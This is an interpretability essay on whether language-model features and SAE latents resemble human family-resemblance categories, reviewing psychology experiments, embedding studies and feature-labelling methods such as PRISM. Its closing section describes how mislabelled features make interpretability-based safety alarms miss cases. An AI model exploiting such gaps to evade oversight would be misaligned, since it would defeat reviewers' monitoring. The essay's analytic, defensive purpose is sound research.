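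Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to make latents more atomic by training a small meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalizing the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions from shared parts. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between different latents' firing by 7.5% and raised the average score of the latents' labels by 7.6%, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%.

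Without the penalty, one latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired on both edible cookies and website cookies. Adding the penalty gave them separate latents. It also separated "too hot" from "me too", and Adobe Flash from a sudden flash. The word "let" had separate latents for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

The two kinds of cookie are a convincing case of a mixture, but we knew that before anyone trained the SAE. It is much less clear that the three uses of "let" are separate concepts. Splitting also didn't make these latents easier to describe. In all four examples, the new latents' labels scored lower on average than the old latent's label. For "too", the old label scored 0.73, while the new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. Perhaps narrow latents are just harder to label.

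The main problem is that the penalty rewards directions that can't be rebuilt from others, whether or not the network uses them separately. Levinson found that too strong a penalty made the correlations worse, and he warns that it can force apart directions that share real structure. He also grants that a latent for Einstein may be worth having even though it can be decomposed. Splits produced by a penalty therefore aren't evidence for either atoms or families.

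### After a latent splits

When a disjunctive latent splits, the most useful check is whether a broad latent remains alongside the narrow ones in a large SAE that allows enough active latents. If the old latent only mixed A and B, and the larger dictionary has a latent for each, the SAE can reconstruct inputs that contain only A well without activating an A + B latent, because the A latent is enough. So if a broad latent still fires on both kinds of input, together with the narrow ones, the network probably has a direction for something A and B share.

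If a latent stayed whole in larger dictionaries, that would be good evidence against a mixture, but it wouldn't show that the latent represents a family. The inputs that activate it could share a hidden common trait, or only a word. A latent for the word "cookies" could survive as long as the network has a direction for that word, however many latents the dictionary has for baking and browsers.

If the broad latent doesn't survive, the next step is to check how many of the new latents each context activates. If recipes activate one and erotica activates another, with hardly any overlap, the old latent was probably a mixture. A latent for games might instead split into latents for rules, winners, skill and fun, with several active on chess and a different combination active on juggling. Those latents would represent the family's traits, not separate kinds of game. Whether the network also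 had a concept of games as a whole would again depend on what later layers use.

Either result should hold across several seeds. Researchers would also need to compare the latent with others that fire about as often, since so many latents fail to recur anyway. The "transform" latent is the closest these studies come to such a test, and Peng and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

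## Do features have the structure of human categories?

Someone who defends a disjunctive feature as a single concept can point to human concepts with this structure, such as "game". But Wittgenstein's evidence about games was only what he and his readers could think of, so it doesn't show how many human categories have this structure, or whether language models organise words in the same way. Psychologists began testing the claim about people in the 1970s, and two recent studies used data from that period to test language models.

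### Listing the attributes of chairs and guns

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) studied six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. In earlier work, people had rated the *typicality* of many items, meaning how good an example of its category each one was. Rosch and Mervis picked 20 items per category to cover the whole range of typicality, from chair to telephone for furniture and from gun to screwdriver for weapons.

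They gave each of 400 students six items, one from each category, and 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes. Two judges then crossed out obvious mistakes. If students had listed an attribute for one item and it was obviously true of another, the judges credited the second item with it too.

Most attributes were true of only some members of a category. Four of the six categories had a single attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category, as "you eat it" is true of fruit but also of bread. The fourth may have come closer to defining its category.

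Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a family resemblance score. An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, and an item's score is the sum of its attributes' weights. A set of letter strings from one of their later experiments shows how this works, with letters as the attributes:

| String | Weights of its letters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 | 15 |
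| XPHMQ | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 19 |
| PHMQB | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 | 21 |
| HMQBL | 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 | 21 |
| MQBLF | 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 19 |
| QBLFS | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

J occurs in one string, so its weight is 1, while M occurs in five. No letter occurs in all six strings, and the first and last strings share no letters. The middle strings score highest because their letters occur most often in the other strings.

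For the six real categories, the items with the highest scores were the most typical. The rank correlation between score and typicality, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The correlation hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithms of the weights. The items in a category had roughly the same number of attributes, so typical items did not score higher simply because they had longer lists.

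They also suggest why people feel sure that all members of a category must share a trait. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared two. For clothing, the figures were 21 and none. (These counts apparently leave out attributes that all 20 items share, because the count for the least typical fruits is zero even though people eat them.) If people think of the best examples when they hear the word "clothing", they will find plenty of common traits and may not notice that a necklace lacks them.

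### Typicality made in the laboratory

A correlation doesn't show that overlapping attributes make an item typical. To test this, Rosch and Mervis had 30 students learn to tell two categories of letter strings apart, with no letters in common between the categories. The students guessed, heard whether they were right, and went on until they made no mistakes. Later they ranked the strings in each category by how well each fitted their idea of it. For categories built like the one in the table, the averages were:

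| Strings | Score | Errors | Response time | Typicality rank (6 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle two | 21 | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| Next two | 19 | 4.4 | 617 ms | 3.4 |
| Outer two | 15 | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |

In a control category where every string had the same score, Rosch and Mervis found no significant differences between the strings on any of the three measures. So overlap within a category can make some members more typical than others, even when the members are meaningless.

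Overlap with other categories also matters. In the last experiment, 20 new students learned categories alongside rivals that used some of the same letters. In the control category, the strings that shared the fewest letters with the rival had an average rank of 5.3, and those that shared the most had an average rank of 1.8. These strings had equal family resemblance scores, so the whole difference came from overlap with the rival. Likewise, the more attributes a pictured car shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the less typical a car it was, with a correlation of −0.86.

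Rosch and Mervis's score is a weighted sum, so a single neuron could compute it. With the letter weights from the first table and a threshold of 14, the neuron's activity would be 1 on the outer strings, 5 on the next two and 7 on the middle two. A feature that represented a human-like family should therefore be more active on its more typical members. The neuron that detects any two of four traits behaves this way.

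### Why typicality counted against definitions

According to *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999), typicality became the most influential argument in psychology against the classical theory of concepts. On that theory, a concept has a definition that all its members, and only its members, satisfy. When people rated fruits as examples of the category, from 1 (best) to 7, an apple got 1.3, a plum 2.3, a fig 4.7 and an olive 6.2. People are also quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical items. If all fruits satisfy the same definition, it is hard to see why some should be better examples than others, or easier to recognise.

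A classical theorist can try to explain the difference by supposing that atypical members have more features than typical ones, and that people check all of an item's features one at a time. Atypical members would then take longer and produce more errors. Laurence and Margolis reply that models like this make ad hoc assumptions and conflict with other data. The assumption that atypical members have more features looks doubtful, because the attribute lists were about equally long for typical and atypical items.

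McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested membership itself by asking 30 students, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but disagreed about whether bookends are. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they also changed their minds between sessions about 22% of the intermediate items, compared with under 3% of the clear ones.

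This is good evidence that "furniture" has a blurred boundary but, as with "tall", that doesn't rule out a common trait. Laurence and Margolis defend definitions in a similar way. A black cat is by definition a cat that is black, and this definition is vague in exactly the cases where the concept is, such as when a cat's colour is between dark grey and black. They admit that nobody has a workable definition of furniture that this reply could apply to.

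### Good and bad odd numbers

If typicality shows that a category has no definition, categories with definitions shouldn't produce it. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman tested this in *What some concepts might not be* (1983), using four categories that psychologists had used before (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

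Armstrong and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, and gave graded ratings for all eight categories. In the second, the researchers timed people as they verified category membership, and people were faster with better examples in both kinds of category. In the third, the researchers first asked a new group whether membership was a matter of degree. These people judged categories like "odd number" to be well defined, but then still gave graded ratings for them.

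Adults report that 400 is a better even number than 798, although both are divisible by two. Graded judgments like these therefore do not show that a category's members are related only by family resemblance.

So we can't infer from graded typicality that a category lacks a common trait. Rosch and Mervis, whose work is used to argue otherwise, wrote in 1975 that their principle applied to categories "regardless of whether or not they have features common to members". One of their experiments supports this. They showed people 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Members of these categories shared many attributes, unlike members of "furniture" or "vehicle", but the correlation between family resemblance and typicality was still between 0.69 and 0.94.

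Armstrong and colleagues suggest explaining this with what they call a dual theory, in which a person has both a concept and a separate procedure for identifying examples of it quickly. For "even number", the concept is divisibility by two, and the ratings might reflect how easily we recognise a number as even. They aren't fully satisfied with this theory either, and argue that lists of features are too poor to describe mental categories in general.

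The dual theory is also compatible with Suits's view that "game" has a definition. People could rate chess a better example of a game than throwing a ball at a wall because they recognise it faster, even if both satisfy the same definition, so we can't tell from the ratings whether he was right.

The attribute lists are more direct evidence that the members of "weapon" or "furniture" lack a defining trait, because they don't rely on typicality. However, they record only what came to mind in 90 seconds, and the students saw one word on each page without the name of its category. Someone who reads "foot" will probably write about toes, and has little reason to mention that people can kick each other. Rosch and Mervis grant that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent defining attributes. The lists do show that people get by without having such a definition ready, which was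 a large part of Wittgenstein's point.

### Sorting insects by their tails

People who can learn a family resemblance category would not necessarily create one. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (1987), Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson asked people to sort a set of unfamiliar items into groups.

The usual design has ten items that vary in four ways. They might be drawings of insects with a long or short tail, a round or pointed head, and so on. If we write 1 for one version of each feature and 0 for the other, the ten items form two families:

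- 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110
- 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001

No feature is common to all members of either family, but each member has at least three of its family's four typical features. Bambrough's five objects are similar in that each lacks a different trait.

Medin and his co-authors found that hardly anyone sorted the items into these families. Most people sorted by a single feature, such as the tail, even when the experimenters changed the materials and the instructions.

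Sorting by the first feature alone is attractive because it is much easier and reduces similarity within the groups very little. 0111 and 1000 change places, which still leaves two groups of five. Two members of the same family share 2.4 of the four features on average, compared with 2.2 for two members of a group sorted by the first feature.

This is awkward for the claim that people naturally build concepts out of overlapping similarities. One reply is that the same research found that people do combine several features when they can see a reason for the features to go together. For example, an animal's wings, hollow bones and nest in a tree go together because they all have to do with flying. This fits Mandelbaum's suspicion that something less visible than resemblance holds a family together.

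The other reply is that people don't usually get their concepts by sorting. A child learns "furniture" from adults who already use the word, and the students who learned the letter strings also had someone to correct them. Feedback lets people learn a category they would never have made up.

This second reply applies fairly well to language models. They learn from text in which people have already used "game" and "furniture" for varied things, so learning the same groupings may help them predict that text. An SAE, by contrast, is trained without labels to describe activations with few latents, which is a little like looking for the simplest sorting rule. I wouldn't put much weight on the analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a latent has the structure of a human category just because the model learned from human language.

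### How similar is "robin" to "bird"?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with the human ratings from the 1970s. They combined data from Rosch's papers and from McCloskey and Glucksberg into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then took each word's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it, from more than 40 models. A static embedding is the one a word has when it enters the network. A contextual embedding comes from a later layer, after the network has combined the word with the surrounding text.

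Shani and colleagues first checked whether the models group words as people do. They used the k-means algorithm to divide the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the agreement between clusters and categories from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

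The researchers then tested typicality. For each item, they measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". If these similarities follow human typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. With static embeddings, the rank correlation with human typicality was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders (models that generate text one token at a time). A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks. The layers that best separated the categories matched human typicality less well than the static embeddings did.

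Decoder models seem to group robins and penguins together without representing which is the more typical bird. This seems to weaken the comparison between features and human categories, especially because most interpretability research is on decoders.

However, comparing items with the category's name doesn't quite test for family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis scored an item by what it shared with the other members of its category, without using the name. They did have some evidence that the name is a fair substitute in people. When 15 people per category rated the similarity of every pair of items, a map based on their ratings put the category's name near the centre, with the most typical items. But the embedding of "furniture" may be in an odd place because the word is more formal than "chair" and has no ordinary plural. A better test would measure how close each item is to the rest of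 its category, which is how Shani and colleagues describe typicality when they set out their framework.

A model may also represent typicality in a way that cosine similarity doesn't reveal. A single direction could track how typical a bird something is, yet have little effect on a cosine computed over hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Shani and colleagues needed access to the embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

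Their most quoted conclusion is that language models compress concepts efficiently while human concepts preserve more meaning. They score a set of clusters by adding the information needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories.

I think this result is close to automatic. People have no embeddings, so the formula has to measure the human categories in the model's embedding space too. K-means searches for clusters that minimize squared distances in that space, while the human categories weren't formed to do so. Even a model whose typicality judgements matched ours perfectly would tend to pass the same test, so the weak correlations with typicality are the more useful finding.

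### Replacing similarity with sets of latents

One might hope that SAE latents would do better than raw embeddings, because a latent is supposed to stand for something closer to an attribute. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with latents. For each word, they gave the model a sentence like "This is a robin" and recorded which latents were active on the word. They call this set the word's signature, and measure the overlap between two signatures *A* and *B* by their Jaccard similarity:

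$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of latents the two words share, divided by the number active on at least one of them. If the letters in the earlier table were latents, JXPHM and XPHMQ would share four out of six, for a similarity of about 0.67. The first and last strings would have a similarity of 0.

The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, with an SAE of about 16,000 latents. The signatures recovered the human categories no better than the model's ordinary activations. For most categories, signature overlap had around zero correlation with human typicality ratings, and it followed the model's own cosine similarities more closely. Bolik and colleagues report broadly similar trends in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

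They had first checked that signatures are meaningful by comparing those of 30,000 snippets of ordinary text. The snippets with the most overlap were often about the same subject. One group was about political conferences, and the overlap was greatest on words for the host city or organisation. So the near-zero correlations don't mean that signatures are just noise.

Treating latents as attributes brings this study closer to Rosch and Mervis than comparing embeddings did. But Bolik and colleagues also compared each item with the category's name. If the name of the letter category shared no latents with the six letter strings, every string would have a similarity of 0 to the name, although the strings' family resemblance scores range from 15 to 21. If we instead compare each string with the other five, the average Jaccard similarity is 0.29 for the outer strings and 0.49 for the middle ones,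 in line with the typicality ranks that students gave them.

Three other properties of the measure could hide a relation with typicality:

- The signatures ignore how active a latent is, so a latent for birds with an activity of 5 on "robin" and 1 on "penguin" would count the same for both.
- All latents count equally, including those that respond to spelling or grammar.
- A word made of several tokens gets the latents of all its tokens, so its signature tends to be larger. Say the name has 50 latents and shares 25 of them with each of two items. If the first item has 50 latents, the similarity is 25/75, or 0.33. If the second has 150, it is 25/175, or 0.14.

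The first is the most serious, because a family resemblance feature should distinguish good examples from poor ones mainly by how active it is.

### When a shovel is yellow

Bolik and colleagues then asked why the signatures match human judgements so poorly. In principle, adding an adjective to a noun should add latents without removing any. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". SAEs can behave this way in a toy model, where the true concepts are known.

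To test this on real models, they built 200 series of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. Looking only at the noun's tokens, they calculated the share of its original latents that were no longer active. This share was typically between 20% and 60%, rising as they added adjectives and often in deeper layers too.

No single cause was found for the lost latents. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had computed the information but the SAE no longer showed it there. On the noun itself, about 80% of these were close to their activation threshold, which suggests that they had faded rather than been actively suppressed. Interference between latents seems too weak to explain the losses. Feature absorption probably isn't the main cause either, because SAEs designed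 to reduce it showed similar trends.

The comparison with people here relies on the intuition that a yellow shovel is fully a shovel. That is surely right about membership, but typicality works differently. In the standard example, a guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Difficulties of this kind led Armstrong and colleagues to their experiments. Human judgements of typicality don't combine by simple addition, so it isn't obviously a failure when latents don't either.

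The lost latents cause a more direct problem for anyone who uses latents to look for family resemblance. Suppose that ten contexts share a trait, and the network has a latent for it that is active in each context with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that the latent is active in all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If several shared traits behaved like this, the latents would show some of them in each context but none in all ten. A researcher would see only overlapping similarities, even though the contexts had several traits in common. Real losses are unlikely to be independent, and the latents for central traits may be more stable than average. Still, researchers should check for a trait with a linear probe or by reading the text before concluding from a list of latents that it is missing.

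### Typicality for a single feature

Both network studies measure how similar words are, using whole embeddings or whole sets of latents. Neither checks whether the contexts that activate a single disjunctive feature form a family. A model could fail both typicality tests and still have a neuron for games that works like the neuron for any two of four traits, or pass both tests while its disjunctive neurons were all mixtures.

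Rosch and Mervis's method would transfer quite easily to a single feature. We could show people the activating contexts one at a time, without the feature's label, and ask them to list the attributes of each. We could then calculate each context's family resemblance score and compare it with the feature's activity in that context. Finding no relation would count against the family reading, provided the sample included contexts with low as well as high activity.

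A strong correlation would prove much less. One appeared for pictures of cars, which have plenty in common, but one can also appear for a mixture of unrelated groups. Suppose that a neuron's contexts are eight recipes and two erotic passages. The recipes all share four attributes, the erotic passages share four different ones, and the two groups have nothing in common. Each recipe scores 4 × 8 = 32 and each erotic passage scores 4 × 2 = 8. If the neuron is also more active on the recipes, as neuron 3024 in GPT-2 XL seems to be, its activity will correlate strongly with the family resemblance scores, and the erotic passages will count as atypical members of the same category as the recipes.

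The difference is in what the least typical members share with the others. A screwdriver is a poor example of a weapon, but it has a handle and a metal shaft like an ice pick, which has a sharp point like a dagger. In the mixture, an erotic passage shares nothing with any of the recipes. Researchers who use typicality to study a feature should therefore focus on the contexts where its activity is low and check whether their attributes also occur where its activity is high.

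## How to label a feature whose contexts share no single trait

Researchers normally give each feature one short label, and people who use the feature later may read only that label. This works well for a feature that responds only to Arabic script. A short label for a disjunctive feature usually leaves out some of its contexts or includes contexts the feature doesn't respond to.

### Narrow labels, broad labels and lists

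A label's *precision* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Its *recall* is the share of activating texts that fit the label.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages. A "games feature" is active on 40 of them: 16 about board games, 12 about card games, 8 about ball games and 4 about singing games. A "citations feature" is active on a different 40: 16 with academic citations, 12 in Korean, 8 with HTTP requests and 4 with dialogue. No other passages fit any of these descriptions, but each of the two broad labels below fits 200 passages.

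| Label for the games feature | Label for the citations feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| board games | academic citations | 100% | 40% |
| leisure activities | text with an unusual format or script | 20% | 100% |
| board, card, ball or singing games | citations, Korean, HTTP requests or dialogue | 100% | 100% |

The narrow labels miss 24 of the 40 activating passages, and the broad ones cover 160 passages that don't activate the feature. The lists score perfectly for both features, so their scores don't distinguish the feature that may represent a family from the one that looks like a mixture.

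The label "games" would be just as accurate as the list for the games feature, and much shorter, but it is available only because English speakers already have the word. There is no word for activities with at least two of the four traits of rules, a winner, skill and fun, a group that includes lawsuits. A labeller would need a longer phrase to describe that group, just as someone whose language lacks the word "sibling" has to say "brother or sister".

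Language models often write labels that are too general to capture what a particular feature does, according to Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey of labelling methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports the same problem and adds that labellers also invent patterns that aren't there. But a labeller who sees only the strongest contexts can write a label that is too narrow, such as "cooking" for neuron 3024.

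### How researchers score a label

The most common way to score a label is to test how well it predicts the feature's activity. In OpenAI's original method, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature is on each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, according to Feldhus and Kopf. They add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because the predicting model may be good at spotting patterns regardless of the label.

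An easier version, called detection, asks the model only whether a given text would activate the feature.

In a third method, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and researchers check whether the feature is more active on them than on random control texts. They often report the AUC, the chance that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a control does. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect score.

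This third method mainly tests precision. Suppose that the games feature is equally active on all 40 of its passages, that the new texts behave like the passages that fit the label, and that ties count as half. "Board games" and the complete list then both get an AUC of 0.98, rather than 1, because 4% of the controls also activate the feature. "Leisure activities" gets only 0.58. A labeller who wants a high score therefore has no reason to mention the other kinds of game.

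A label may score badly for at least four reasons. The labeller may have missed a better short label, the feature may have no pattern anyone could describe, an accurate description may exist but be too long, or the scoring model may be at fault.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring model matters by scoring the same kind of labels for GPT-2 XL neurons with texts written by four language models. The best labels had an average AUC of 0.85 with texts by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.71 with DeepSeek R1, 0.61 with Phi-4 and 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. They call the other scores "slightly lower", but 0.58 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their labels still scored higher than OpenAI's with all four models, so comparisons between methods may be more reliable than the scores themselves. Zhang and Wang warn that such scores depend on the test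 texts, on the models that write and judge the labels, and on how finely we divide concepts.

To find out what is at fault, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. If a longer label scores much better on new texts, the limit on length was a problem. They could also give the judge 20 activating passages and no label, much as Wittgenstein thought we explain the word "game" by giving examples. If the judge can then predict which new passages activate the feature, there is a pattern that the label failed to express. Success wouldn't show that the feature is a family, though, since a judge could also learn a mixture of unrelated patterns from examples.

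### PRISM

PRISM is a labelling method that gives each feature five descriptions instead of one. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on web texts of 512 tokens each, rank them by the feature's average activity, and take 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1%.
2. Convert the texts into lists of numbers with a sentence-embedding model, and use k-means to divide them into five clusters.
3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most active texts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask it to describe their common pattern.

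The first step makes it less likely that one kind of context will displace the others, as recipes did for neuron 3024. But it leaves out weaker contexts, where we would expect to find a family's less typical members. When Kopf and colleagues drew texts from the lower three quarters of the activity range, the best descriptions scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.65 for randomly assigned descriptions.

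They tested PRISM on about 60 features from each of four models. The existing labels in this table are OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' for the rest, and all the scores are AUCs:

| Features | Existing label | Average of the five descriptions | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
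| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best descriptions of neurons did much better than the existing labels, but the average ones did about the same. Part of the difference comes from having five attempts, since even random descriptions scored 0.52 on average and 0.65 for the best of five. PRISM with a single cluster, and so a single description, scored 0.75, which is 0.23 above the average random description. The best of five real descriptions was 0.20 above the best of five random ones. On this evidence, most of the improvement could come from better sampling and a better labeller rather than from allowing several descriptions.

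This is a little unfair to PRISM, because its several descriptions are meant to cover more of the feature's contexts, and the AUC hardly measures coverage. A better test would be to take activating texts that the labeller hadn't seen and count how many fit at least one of the five descriptions.

PRISM had no clear advantage for SAE latents. Its best description tied with the existing label in GPT-2 Small and did slightly worse in Gemma. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports the opposite for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus labeled 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the labels to predict their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents.

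The scoring may explain some of the disagreement. PRISM's test averages a latent's activity over a whole text, and the published formula gives no credit for ties. A latent that is inactive on both a target text and a control ties at zero, so a latent that rarely fires could score badly even with a good label. If the code follows the formula, this might also explain why the Gemma descriptions averaged 0.43, worse than guessing, even though the latents were more active on average on the target texts than on the controls.

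Clustering by topic can miss a shared spelling. For latent 4369 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, PRISM's descriptions include "A person's name containing 'ib'" and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". The company is usually called IBM, and "fibrosis" contains "ib", so the latent may simply detect those two letters rather than a mixture of unrelated topics. The second description scored 0.99 although it doesn't mention the letters. This mistake is more likely because PRISM instructs the labeller not to quote words from the texts and to "try to find overarching concepts instead".

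### Similar descriptions and related contexts

PRISM also measures how polysemantic a feature is. It embeds the five descriptions and averages the cosine similarities of the ten pairs. This average is called the "polysemanticity score", but confusingly, a *low* score means that the feature is polysemantic.

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM's scores with human judgements. Seven people read the clusters for eight features, wrote their own descriptions, and rated the similarity of those descriptions from 0 to 1. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. For a Gemma latent whose five descriptions were all about time, both the rating and the score were high. This is decent evidence that the embedding model measures similarity roughly as people do. But the participants weren't asked whether dissimilar descriptions could belong to one concept, which a defender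 of family resemblance would want to know.

We can't settle that question with average similarity, just as we couldn't use it to distinguish the four games from a mixture. By the same measure, a family whose five descriptions have the traits AB, BC, CD, DE and EA has an average similarity of 0.25. Five descriptions of a mixture of three unrelated concepts average 0.3 if three descriptions cover one concept, and 0.2 if two of the concepts get two descriptions each, so the family's average falls between those of the two mixtures.

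The ten separate similarities would be more useful than their average because they would show that the family's descriptions form a ring, each partly similar to two others, while the mixture's fall into separate groups. The fixed number of clusters could still mislead us. A feature with eight unrelated triggers would get only five descriptions, so some would have to cover more than one trigger. A vague description of such a cluster could make it look related to the rest.

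### Do label scores measure polysemanticity?

If mixtures are hard to label, one might use label scores to compare how polysemantic whole SAEs are. Mencattini and colleagues tested this idea with public SAEs for Gemma and nine published metrics. One metric, AutoInterp, uses language models to write and judge labels. Another, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents identify a known category.

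Nobody has a list of the true concepts in Gemma, so they couldn't check the metrics directly. Instead, they relied on their theorem about the trade-off between rate, distortion and polysemanticity. If one SAE uses fewer active latents than another and also makes smaller errors, they expect it to be at least as polysemantic. They counted how often each metric ranked such a pair in the opposite order. In their view, a perfect metric should never do so, and a random one would do so half the time.

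| Metric | Wrong order, TopK SAEs | Wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

AutoInterp performed worst of the nine metrics on both kinds of SAE, although it is by far the most expensive. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no common metric clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that metrics based on language models may be particularly unreliable.

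However, the test is stricter than the theorem allows. The theorem is about the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits on rate and error, and a real SAE may be more polysemantic than it needs to be. In the earlier worked example with concepts A and B, three of the dictionaries have the same rate: {A + B}, {A, A + B}, and {A, B} with one latent active at a time. The dictionary {A, A + B} makes smaller errors than {A + B} and is also less polysemantic. The test would count this as a mistake, so even the true measure of polysemanticity would get one of the three pairs wrong, about the same as sparse probing's 35%. If the better SAEs in a collection were better in every way, a perfect metric could fail on every pair.

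AutoInterp's result may mean only that SAEs with fewer active latents and smaller errors also had latents that were easier to label. It doesn't show that the labels were bad. An accurate list of contexts would also score high for a mixture.

### Other ways to write a label

A label doesn't have to be a short phrase. Here are four ways to label the neuron that fires on any two of the four traits, with an invented effect for the last:

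| Format | Label |
|---|---|
| Short phrase | games |
| Central example with variations | chess and activities like it, with less activity for those that resemble it less |
| List with links | chess (all four traits), a lawsuit (rules, winner, skill), juggling (skill, fun), a coin toss (rules, winner) |
| Effects | makes "won" and "played" more likely |

Labeling a feature by a central example fits what psychologists found about categories such as furniture, and it shows the reader where to expect the most activity. But it works badly for a mixture. Labeling neuron 3024 "recipes and similar texts" would imply that erotica is an unusual kind of recipe. This kind of label also leaves unclear which similarities matter. A reader who knows only that chess is central to a neuron can't tell whether a lawsuit or a chess-themed mug should activate it.

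A list with links names the traits that connect the cases, so a reader can predict that a spelling contest will activate the neuron and a hot bath won't. For the citations feature, the labeller would have to leave the links blank or invent some. This format is therefore the most useful of the four for telling a family from a mixture, provided that someone tests the links on new texts. It is also the longest, and it helps only if the labeller has found the right traits. A labeller who looked for links between computing and medicine for latent 4369 would miss the letters "ib".

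A description of effects, such as the output-centric labels of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, covers what a feature does but not when it is active. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies this idea to images. Its method gives a model a blank white image, artificially activates one latent in the part that processes images, and prompts the model to describe the image. The method uses no example pictures, so misleading details in them can't affect the answer. But if a latent represented both cats and cars, the answer might mention only one of them. A latent whose effect depends on the rest of the image might also do something quite different on a real photograph.

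### What a safety reviewer could conclude

If a reviewer uses a feature as an alarm for some kind of behaviour, errors in its label become errors in the alarm. For the games feature, 24 of the 40 alarms would be false if the reviewer relied on the label "board games", and the alarm would miss 160 of the 200 relevant passages if the label were "leisure activities". Similarly, a feature labelled "fraud" would give false alarms if it also responded to poker bluffs and stage magic, and one labelled "deception" would miss cases if it did not respond to misleading statistics. Missed cases are more dangerous than false alarms, because a false alarm at least gives someone a reason to check the passage.

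A central example would let the reviewer say which inputs should set off the alarm most strongly, but not where the alarm stops responding. With a list whose links had passed tests on new inputs, the reviewer could also predict how the alarm responds to untried combinations. A tested description of the feature's effects would instead let the reviewer predict what changes if someone suppresses the feature.

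Elhage and colleagues hoped to go further and list all of a model's features, so that people could check whether any were dangerous. Smith doubts that this could ever certify a model as safe, because every important part of the computation would have to appear as a feature, and people would have to be able to understand each feature on its own. He argues that a system can be disposed to do something without representing it anywhere. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, but nothing inside them represents that goal. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, and there may be no single part of the system that represents the reason for the choice.

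These examples show that such cases are possible, but not that they are common in language models. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights. But anyone who offers a guarantee has to rule such cases out. Barez and colleagues also warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

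Disjunctive features would make a catalogue less reliable even if it were complete. A reviewer might approve a feature because its label is harmless, although the label omits a few of the feature's contexts. Smith mentions an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents. If one label in a thousand omitted a dangerous context, its catalogue would contain 34,000 such labels. Each entry should therefore record the label's recall, so that a reviewer can see how much of the feature's activity the label leaves unexplained.

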